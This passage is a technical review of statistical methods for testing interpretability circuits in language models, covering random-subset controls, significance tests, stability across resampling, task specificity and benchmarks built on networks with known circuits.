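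The choice of random draw can matter even in later layers. For IOI in OLMo, the first control happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, so Xu described the advantage of the selected heads as "essentially infinite". Over ten draws, the controls lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio of the selected heads' effect to the controls' effect fell to 4.8. This ratio is unreliable when the controls' effect is close to zero, so the difference between the two effects, about 25 points, is a better summary.

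Some of Xu's measurements may also be unreliable. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest a problem with Xu's test. The three larger models all preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts, so their results may be unaffected.

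### Matching activation size and frequency

Ablating two sets with the same number of units can remove very different amounts of information from the residual stream. This is most obvious for learned features, since a few may be strongly active on a prompt while most are inactive. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches ablations by the size of what they remove instead of the number of features.

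For a set of features $S$ with activations $a_S$, let $\text{Dec}(a_S)$ be their combined contribution to the residual stream. The procedure takes other features from the same pool of candidates, in random order, and adds them to the control until

$$\Big|\,\lVert \text{Dec}(a_{\text{control}})\rVert - \lVert \text{Dec}(a_S)\rVert\,\Big| \le \tau\,\lVert \text{Dec}(a_S)\rVert$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector and $\tau$ is the tolerance. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the length of the control's contribution must be within 10% of the length of the original one.

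Matching the length of the combined contribution can make the control contain far more features than the tested set. Suppose the tested set is one feature with a contribution of length 5, and each random feature contributes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. The combined length of $n$ such vectors is $\sqrt{n}$, so the control needs 25 features. If the vectors all pointed the same way, it would need only five. Such a control shows whether the choice of features matters when the amount removed is fixed, but it no longer matches the number of features.

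A second concern is that many random features aren't active at all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from 425,984 learned features, of which only about 10,700 to 31,100 received a score on any one prompt. Most random draws from the full collection would therefore remove very little. The study drew its controls only from features that had received a score on at least one training prompt.

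This control is a sensible minimum, but it has a major weakness, because many of its features may have been inactive on most test prompts. A feature had to rank in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts to enter the circuit, but it needed a score on only one prompt out of 1,000 to enter the control. A stricter control would choose features that are active about as often as those in the circuit. This would let us tell whether the circuit's features matter because of what they represent or only because they are active more often.

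The same concern applies to individual weights in a sparse model, where most weights are zero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) draws random nonzero weights from the same matrices as the tested weights. If zeros were included, about three quarters of the weights drawn from a network that is 75% zeros would have no effect.

### A baseline for single edges

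Random subsets can also help us judge whether a single edge in a circuit matters. We would like to compare it with edges that don't matter, but we don't know in advance which those are. Shi and colleagues create such edges by adding a random path to the circuit and assuming that the behaviour doesn't need it. They call the result an inflated circuit.

They then remove one of the new edges and measure how much the output changes. The effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ is the average absolute change in the task score $s$ across prompts $x$:

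$$\delta(e,C) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|s(C,x) - s(C\setminus e,x)\right|$$

Repeating the procedure with many random paths gives a reference distribution for the effect of an unneeded edge. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 random edges for IOI and for greater-than, and 1,000 for each of the other circuits. An edge in the circuit should have a larger effect than at least 90% of the random edges.

Every edge of the induction circuit passed the test, while the IOI and greater-than circuits both contained unnecessary edges. The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit. Its main results list the circuit as passing, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges had clearly larger effects than the random ones. The random edges for this circuit had effects close to zero, so even an edge with a very small effect could pass. An edge that passes has a larger effect than a randomly added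 one, but it may still be unimportant.

The method can also reject edges that matter. For example, if we apply it to components of the toy network, A looks unnecessary in the circuit of A, B and C, because removing A alone has no more effect than adding the inert block D and removing it again. Wang and colleagues' minimality test avoids this mistake by removing B first, but it requires searching for the right components to remove.

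### Matching too closely

Each added matching criterion rules out another explanation for the circuit's score, but it can also remove the effect that researchers want to measure. In the toy network, suppose we compare A and C only with other pairs that contain C. All eight pairs have a necessity of 1 because they share C, the one component that makes the circuit necessary. The excess is therefore 0, as if the circuit had no special importance.

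We can still use the same pairs to test what A adds once C is present, but not whether the circuit as a whole matters. Only one of the eight, B with C, can produce the behaviour on its own, so their average sufficiency is 0.125 and the circuit's excess is 0.875.

Attribution scores pose this problem in practice because they usually determine which components belong to the circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares a set of nodes it calls bridges with other nodes. The two groups have equal numbers of nodes of each type, in each layer and in each range of selection scores. This design is good for testing whether bridges differ from other nodes with similar scores, and the answer varied between tasks.

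Matching the control to the circuit on attribution scores would be a poor way to test whether the circuit is necessary. If the scores are accurate, ablating the control should do about as much damage as ablating the circuit. The difference in damage would then be close to 0 even if the model depended heavily on the circuit.

Layer and component type can cause the same difficulty, depending on the claim. If researchers claim that five particular heads copy a name to the output, they should draw the control from the same layers, because depth could explain the damage and isn't part of the claim. If they claim that the model does the copying in its last few layers, a control from those layers would hide what they want to show, so they should draw from the whole model and match only size and type.

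Close matching also reduces the number of components that researchers can test, since some have no counterpart outside the circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* therefore ablates both the full set of bridges and the smaller subset that it could match. Researchers could do the same for the EAP-IG circuits in Gemma 2 2B by comparing a few of their MLP blocks with the two to six blocks outside the circuit. This would be a fair comparison for those blocks, but most of the circuit would have no control.

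## Turning the comparison into a statistical test

Researchers can compare the circuit's score with the scores of random subsets in several ways. They can report the difference from the random average, the percentage of sampled subsets that the circuit beats, or a z-score, which divides that difference by the standard deviation of the random scores. They can also test whether the circuit would beat a required share of all possible subsets.

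### Four ways to report the same comparison

We can report the toy network's comparison between the circuit of A and C and all 45 pairs of components in several ways.

| | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit's score | 1 | 1 |
| Difference from the random mean | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Pairs that the circuit beats | 43 of 45 (96%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| z-score | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Beats at least 90% of pairs | yes | no |

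The circuit has a perfect necessity score, but it fails the 90% requirement because nine other pairs also have perfect scores. A paper that reports a percentile should therefore explain how it treats ties.

The z-score for sufficiency is misleading because the random scores don't follow a bell curve. Of the 45 pairs, 43 score 0 and the other two score 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. Under a bell curve, fewer than one pair in 500,000 would score that high.

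A z-score can also be too low. Suppose 95 of 100 random subsets have a necessity of 0, and the other five contain a critical component and have a necessity of 1. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so a circuit with a necessity of 0.4 has a z-score of only 1.6, although it beats 95% of the subsets. If every random subset has the same score, the standard deviation is 0 and the z-score is undefined. Xu's greater-than test had this problem, because removing random heads never changed the accuracy.

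The difference from the mean is the easiest to interpret because it keeps the units of the score, but it doesn't measure how unusual the circuit is. It is best to report it with the share of random subsets the circuit beats, the number of draws and a plot of the random scores.

### How many random subsets must a circuit beat?

In a large network, we can score only a sample of the possible subsets, so a circuit may beat most of them by luck. Shi and colleagues allow for this with a binomial test. Their null hypothesis for sufficiency is that the circuit is more faithful than less than 90% of all the random circuits they could have drawn. If it beats $t$ of $n$ random circuits, the p-value is the probability of beating at least that many when the true share is exactly 90%:

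$$p = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{\,n-k}$$

With their 100 draws and a 5% significance level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 random circuits to pass ($p = 0.024$), since beating 95 gives $p = 0.058$. A circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits, which is only slightly above the required share, would pass only about 44% of the time.

The other common test uses the circuit's rank. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a p-value of this kind for interpretability claims in general. If $b$ of $K$ random subsets do at least as well as the circuit, then

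$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

The added 1s prevent the p-value from reaching 0, which no finite number of draws could justify. With 100 draws, it can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The null hypothesis here is that the circuit is a draw from the reference distribution, which would make it equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ subsets. The binomial test instead treats the circuit as fixed and checks whether it beats the required share of subsets. The two tests require a circuit to beat different numbers of subsets at the 5% level.

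| Random subsets drawn | Binomial test, required share 90% | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | can't pass | can't pass |
| 19 | can't pass | 19 |
| 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 96 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 916 | 951 |

The two tests have the same cut-off at 100 draws only by coincidence. Suppose a circuit truly beats 93% of random subsets. As the number of draws grows, the binomial p-value approaches 0, because 93% is more than 90%, while the rank p-value approaches 0.07, because 7% of random subsets do at least as well as the circuit.

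For the same reason, passing the binomial test doesn't rule out that the circuit is just a lucky random subset. A random subset submitted as the circuit would pass about 5% of the time with 100 draws, 8.5% with 1,000 and almost 10% with a very large number. Researchers who want to rule out luck should use the rank test or require a higher share than 90%. Xu's ten draws are too few for either test.

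### Variation between prompts and discovery runs

Both p-values allow for chance in the choice of random subsets. Drawing more subsets reduces that uncertainty, but different prompts would still change the scores of the circuit and the random subsets, and another discovery run might still return a different circuit.

We can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the difference in score between the circuit and the random subsets depends on the choice of prompts. We draw a new set of the same size from the existing prompts, allowing repeats, and score the circuit and the random subsets on it. We repeat this many times and measure the spread of the difference. We should use the same resampled set for the circuit and the random subsets each time, because some prompts are harder for all of them.

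Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied both kinds of variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt in an IOI dataset. The coefficient of variation of an edge's effect across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was often about 0.5. For scores from edge attribution patching, it was often above 1, so the estimates varied more, relative to their mean, than the effects they were meant to approximate.

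These numbers apply to single prompts. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the coefficients to about 0.05 and 0.1, so the average for a strong edge is fairly reliable. Edges near the cut-off for inclusion are more of a problem, because a small change in their averages can move them in or out of the circuit.

The team then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets of the same type, and on paraphrased prompts. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The table gives the average over all pairs of circuits.

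| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
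| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The bootstrap average is 0.56, which is the overlap two 100-edge circuits would have if they shared 72 edges. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement is perfectly stable, but this means little because the circuit seems to have only one edge.

Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. On bootstrap datasets, the IOI circuits in the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts. On new datasets, this error fell from 0.66 to 0.15 in Llama-3.2-1B. Resampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the datasets probably differed in some other way, such as size. The results are good evidence that a single discovery run can be unreliable, but they don't show how stable a faithful circuit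 would be.

The settings of the discovery method mattered too. For greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two configurations found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, where the difference in size allows at most 0.36. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They acknowledge that the index counts all edges equally, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by less important edges that change between resamples.

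Bayat Makou and colleagues found some evidence of such a core when they compared the three copying circuits from each word-frequency condition. Between 57 and 82% of the edges that appeared in all five conditions were in all three circuits for a condition, compared with 1 to 2% of the edges specific to one frequency band. Keeping only the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

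The repeated runs also changed the conclusion about rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so nearly all the difference between bands was ordinary variation between runs. Without the same-band figure, the low overlap between bands could look like evidence of separate mechanisms. Random edge sets of this size would overlap by about 0.01.

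### A searched circuit against unsearched subsets

Discovery methods select components with high scores, so a discovered circuit can score higher than random subsets even if its score reflects only noise.

Suppose that none of 100 components affects a behaviour. Because the number of prompts is limited, each component still has a measured effect, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten largest effects add up to about 17. The totals for random sets of ten components average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the selected set's total is higher than almost all of them and has a z-score above 5. But on new prompts, its expected total is 0.

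The simplest remedy is to find the circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues split each dataset of 1,500 sequences into 1,050 for discovery, 225 for choosing the method's threshold and 225 for the final evaluation. The shared task run by Arad and colleagues used a private test set for the same purpose. In the example above, testing on new prompts would immediately show the problem with the selected set.

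Even on new prompts, a method may produce good scores from structure that has nothing to do with learning the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe on a version of the language model BERT with random weights could classify film reviews as positive or negative better than chance, even on reviews it hadn't seen in training.

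The paper therefore proposes repeating the entire procedure on networks that can't contain the claimed mechanism, or with shuffled labels, and comparing the best result from each repetition with the original result. The baseline then benefits from searching as much as the original result did. The rank formula still applies, with $K$ now the number of repetitions.

The team tried this with 100 randomised networks for each of three probing tasks. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly. In Pythia-160m, probes for the location of places beat the randomised baseline by a wide margin in the final layers, although much of the information was already in the model's input vectors.

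These experiments covered probes, so we can't use them to estimate how many published circuits would pass. To apply the idea to IOI, we could choose at random which of the two names counts as correct on each prompt, and search for a circuit that favours the "correct" names. We would have to compare raw logit differences, because the full model's average difference on these shuffled targets is close to 0, and the normalised score would divide by it.

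Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 repetitions. That is practical with attribution patching, but much less so with slower methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their full discovery pipeline, so repeating it 19 times would take about 14,000.

### Testing many edges or circuits

If we test 75 circuits at the 5% level and none is better than a random subset, we should still expect three or four to pass. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a famous example of this problem. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses because it tested many locations without correcting for their number.

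The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which for 75 circuits gives 0.05/75, or 0.00067. With 100 random subsets, the rank p-value can't fall below 0.0099, so no circuit could pass even if it beat every subset. We would need at least 1,499 random subsets per circuit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, rather than the chance of having any. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position times $0.05/m$, and accepts that result and all those before it. If all 75 circuits had a p-value of 0.0099, the last would be below its limit of 0.05, so all 75 would pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this procedure in their comparisons of circuits.

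Shi and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction in their test of single edges, where it makes the test easier for a circuit to pass. Their null hypothesis was that an edge beats the required 90% of random edges, so rejecting it marks the edge as unnecessary. The correction makes the significance level stricter, so fewer edges are marked as unnecessary and more circuits count as minimal. The difference is small with 1,000 random edges. For a circuit of 50 edges, the correction means that an edge must beat about 87% of them, rather than about 88%, to avoid being marked as unnecessary.

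No correction can account for tests that a paper doesn't report. Researchers can choose the reference distribution, the required share, the metric and the ablation method, so they could try many combinations and report only the one that worked. Shi and colleagues warn about this risk. Making these choices before looking at the results would reduce it.

### Failing to find a difference

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a circuit is equivalent to the full model. They counted the prompts on which the circuit scored higher than the model, and their null hypothesis was that this happens on 40 to 60% of prompts. A circuit passed if they could not reject the null. None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 3 to 10%.

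Those rejections are informative, but a pass would not have proved that a circuit and the model were equivalent, because a circuit passes more easily when the test uses fewer prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 30% of prompts. If that is 60 of 200 prompts, the p-value is about 0.002 and the circuit fails. If it is 6 of 20, the p-value is 0.26 and the circuit passes.

To support equivalence, we should reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the true share of prompts on which the circuit outscores the model is outside 40 to 60%. We then need to reject both the hypothesis that the share is 40% or less and the hypothesis that it is 60% or more. If the circuit outscores the model on 100 of 200 prompts, each p-value is about 0.003, so we can conclude that the share is between 40 and 60%. With 10 of 20, each p-value is 0.24, and we can't tell whether it is.

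Even then, we would know only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores far higher than the model on half the prompts and far lower on the other half would look equivalent to it. A perfect copy of the model would look different, because it never scores higher. Shi and colleagues couldn't apply the test to two of the circuits they studied, which came from synthetic models and matched those models exactly.

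The same problem affects their test of whether removing a circuit eliminates all information about the task. They checked whether the remaining network's scores were statistically independent of the full model's. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669, while IOI and docstring failed with p-values of 0.01. But the measured dependence rounded to 0.001 for all three, so the induction circuit may have passed because its test was less sensitive. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real difference.

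Bayat Makou and colleagues reported that circuits for rare and common words don't compute different things, and they checked whether their test could have detected a difference. They calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own frequency band if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also trained small transformers to use different components for two rules, and their procedure detected the difference. These checks make a large difference between the bands unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

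## Stricter comparisons: other tasks' circuits and networks with known circuits

A circuit can outperform every matched random subset and still explain little about how the model does the task. It may consist of components that the model uses for everything it does, or it may be one of many circuits that would have scored equally well. Researchers therefore also compare a circuit with circuits for other tasks, circuits found on other data, and circuits that they have built into a network themselves.

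### Two measures of specificity

To find out whether circuits are specific, we can ablate each task's circuit in turn and measure the damage to every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* summarises such results with a specificity gap. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and $n$ is the number of tasks, then

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

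A gap of 0 means that a task suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's.

Barez and colleagues use a ratio instead. With $s(C,B)$ as the average effect of ablating circuit $C$ on behaviour $B$,

$$\text{specificity}(C,A) = \frac{|s(C,A)|}{\sum_{B}|s(C,B)|}$$

The sum covers the target behaviour $A$ and a set of control behaviours. The ratio is 1 if ablating the circuit affects only its own task. A circuit that damages all behaviours equally scores 1 divided by the number of behaviours, so a score of 0.33 indicates no specificity with three behaviours but strong specificity with twenty.

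The gap compares different circuits on the same task, while the ratio compares one circuit's effects across tasks. They can disagree, as in this made-up example of accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Circuit removed | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Loss on task 3 | Gap for its own task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1's | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Task 2's | 20 | 30 | 10 | −5 | 0.50 |
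| Task 3's | 20 | 10 | 30 | −5 | 0.50 |

Task 1's circuit damages every task equally, yet it has by far the largest gap because it does more damage than the other two circuits, which may be only because it is bigger. Task 2's circuit harms its own task most, but its gap is negative because task 1's circuit harms task 2 even more. Publishing the whole table of losses is therefore safest. The ratio also requires a common scale for all behaviours, and its absolute values count an improvement on another task as damage.

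### Six tasks, five models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured the gap on two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and challenge sets of the ARC science exam. A task's circuit contains only the units found on at least half of the prompts. The last column of the table gives the median share of a single prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

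| Units | Attribution method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation | Share in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 4.5% |

With EAP-IG, removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks did hardly more harm than removing another task's. Removing the same circuits had done much more harm than removing the study's random controls of equal size and type, so that comparison had not shown that the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. With relevance patching, the average gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were above 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and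 1.1 points.

The main reason is that circuits for different tasks overlap. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means that they shared about 72% of their components. Two random sets that each contained a tenth of the model would have an index of about 0.05. In Gemma 2, the circuit for evaluating expressions such as "true and false" was identical to the one for IOI. The two attribution methods' circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

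A gap near 0 may also have been hard to avoid with circuits of this kind. The EAP-IG circuits in Gemma 2 2B include most of its MLP blocks, and a model without those probably can't do any task. Removing either the task's own circuit or another task's would then reduce accuracy to the floor, leaving almost no gap. Results for much smaller circuits support this explanation. When circuits contained only the top 1% of components, the one for addition was specific in most models. The study therefore gives good evidence that circuits this large don't isolate a task, but not that heads and MLP blocks never specialise.

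The team also looked for task-specific components inside the overlapping circuits by splitting each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, then ablating each part separately. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually damaged the other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

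In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Another attended to the words that mattered for each task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. Both patterns are consistent with general-purpose components, but the analysis covered only 16 prompts per task and didn't include the MLP blocks.

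This affects how to interpret overlapping circuits. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* objects that components can also overlap because every task needs them. The objection is weaker for heads than for MLP blocks, since so few heads were common to all six tasks in Llama. Comparing these heads with those for an unrelated task would show how much of the 78% overlap also occurs between unrelated tasks.

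### Neurons and features

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but some of their gap could come from differences in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for colour questions has about 6,900 neurons, while the other five average about 1,200, so removing it should do more damage even if it isn't specific to the task. The ARC challenge set is a better test because its circuit has only about 170 neurons and the others average about 2,600. The model still lost at least 55% of its accuracy on that task when this circuit was removed, compared with around 30% for the other tasks' circuits. Because the ARC circuit is so much smaller, its larger effect is strong evidence of specificity.

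However, neuron circuits are less consistent across prompts. The task's circuit contains only about 4% of the neurons that the method selected for a typical prompt. On IOI, removing the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as neuron circuits but much less consistent than circuits of heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. On average, 17.3% of a prompt's features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Feature circuits needed only about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits.

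On IOI, removing the 256 features common to most prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top tenth of each prompt's own features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. The team concludes that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. That is plausible, but a prompt's top tenth contains about 1,100 to 3,100 features, and removing that many could do more damage than removing 256 even if none of them selected the name. Testing the conclusion therefore requires a control that removes equally many random features.

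### Different circuits for the same task

A specific circuit may still not be the only one. In the toy network, whose output is $4c(a+b-ab)$, the circuits {A, C} and {B, C} both reproduce the full output but share only C. Someone who found {A, C} on one dataset and {B, C} on another might conclude that the network handles the two kinds of input differently. A transfer test guards against this mistake by running each circuit on the data used to find the other.

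Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models. When they ran the same discovery method three times on words of similar frequency, only 21 to 27% of the edges in the largest model appeared in all three circuits. Yet in every model, the circuits were on average about as accurate on each other's test data as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

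Transfer between rare and common words was less even. In the largest model, circuits found on the rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on the more common words, but circuits found on the more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on the rarer ones. Circuit size explains this difference better than a separate mechanism for rare words does, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and tended to contain the edges of the circuits for more common words. The asymmetry also reversed in four of the five models on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

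The team also tested which edges the circuits needed. The universal core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, retained 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70 million parameters, so those models' circuits kept nearly all their accuracy without the edges found in only one or two conditions.

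The toy network shows how such a large difference can arise. Suppose five discovery runs each return either {A, C} or {B, C}. If both circuits appear at least once, only C is common to all five runs, and C can't do anything alone. But either A or B must appear in at least three runs, so the components found in most runs are C and one of the two heads. This pair has a perfect sufficiency score.

The same example limits what the 99% can establish, because the majority core in the toy network is just another working circuit, not a mechanism that all five runs found. In the Pythia models, the result shows that good performance doesn't require edges specific to one frequency band. It doesn't show that all the circuits perform the same internal steps, although the paper's title, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, suggests they do. Two different methods of copying would also pass a transfer test if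 each worked on both rare and common words.

The team also replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with that from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from the layer where the replacement worked best, which was close to the output in most of the models. The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, in which case replacing it would reveal little about how the model reached that answer.

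Other checks made specialisation by frequency look unlikely. EAP-IG selected substantially different edges for different frequency bands, but its circuits were at most 4.6 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on others. In the agreement task, edges specific to one band helped on the other bands 94 to 99% as much as on their own. Their advantage on their own band was statistically significant in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 points.

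### A test with a real difference

Finding that circuits are interchangeable means little if the test would give the same result for circuits that aren't. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates which rule to use. Under the first rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and output the token that followed it. Under the second, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and output the partner it memorised for the final token during training.

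Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the team checked whether the rules used separate components:

- Ablating all the attention heads in the last three of the four layers had to disrupt copying but not recall of the memorised pairs.
- Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers had to disrupt recall but not copying.

Six models passed, and in all six the procedure then detected the difference. The Jaccard index averaged 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. When choosing between the two rules' answers, a circuit for one rule was right on only 58% of the other rule's prompts. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other and, on average, slightly lowered its accuracy. In the frequency experiments, by contrast, edges specific to one band gave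 other bands at least 81% of the benefit they gave their own.

This check is valuable because it shows that the procedure doesn't find everything interchangeable. But it is an easy case. The two rules give different answers to otherwise identical prompts, so a circuit that implements only one of them has to fail on the other. The experiment also included only models in which the rules clearly used different components. It doesn't show whether the procedure would detect two mechanisms that give the same answers, or two that share most of their components.

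### Three tests on known and published circuits

Other researchers start with networks whose correct circuit they know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each step of the program has a known place in the network. Shi and colleagues used two compiled models to check their tests of whether a circuit is equivalent to the full model, whether the remaining network's scores are independent of the full model's, and whether the circuit is minimal. They call these tests idealised because a perfect circuit should pass all three. For independence, they compare the measured dependence with the dependence after randomly shuffling how the scores are paired.

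One compiled model reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a text. Researchers had found the remaining four circuits in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportion (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
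| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, so the tests don't reject a circuit that is correct and complete. These circuits count as equivalent because they match their models exactly. Each of the four published circuits failed at least one test, even though it was more faithful than random circuits of the same size.

The two circuits that failed all three tests come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. Larger networks may spread a behaviour over more components, so that no small circuit could pass. Or the right circuit may be harder to find in a larger network, so that researchers have missed parts of it and included parts that don't belong. We can't tell from these tests which explanation is right, because nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2 small.

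The independence test can also pass a proposed circuit when the network can still do the task without it. For example, if the remaining network scored exactly 3 on every prompt, its score would be independent of the full model's, because a constant is independent of everything. We should therefore read the result alongside the necessity score, which would be low in this case.

### From built networks to trained ones

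Compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones. *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers from 2024, narrows this difference by training networks to follow a known program. During training, the developers replace a component's activation with its value on another input, and reward the network if its output changes as the program's would. They also penalise the network if components that the program doesn't use affect the output.

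Mueller and colleagues included one of these networks, trained on a simplified version of IOI, in the MIB benchmark. Because the correct edges are known, they could measure how well a method's ranking of edges separates the correct ones from the rest, rather than how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

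We can apply the same score to components of the toy network, where the correct circuit is A, B and C. Suppose a method ranks C first and A second, followed by the seven inert components, with B last. Every circuit of two or more components built from this ranking has perfect sufficiency. But only 14 of the 21 pairs of a correct and an inert component are in the right order, so the ranking scores 0.67. Comparing the ranking with the known circuit therefore reveals that it misses the backup, B, which sufficiency can't reveal. The known circuit must be the correct one for the ablation method in use, since the correct circuit can depend on that method even when the program is known.

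If a method can't recover the circuit in a small built network with a single clean route to the answer, even with the right ablation, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success on a built network is weaker evidence about how the method will do on trained ones, because built networks lack much of what makes trained ones difficult. A network that performs only one task can't be used to test whether a method mistakes general machinery for a task-specific circuit. If everything outside the circuit is inert, almost any random subset is also easy to beat.

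A harder test would include the complications found in trained models. For example, researchers could train a network on several tasks that all depend on the same early MLP blocks, and give one task a backup route that activates only when the main route fails. They would know in advance which components are general, specific or replaceable, and could check whether the scores distinguish them.
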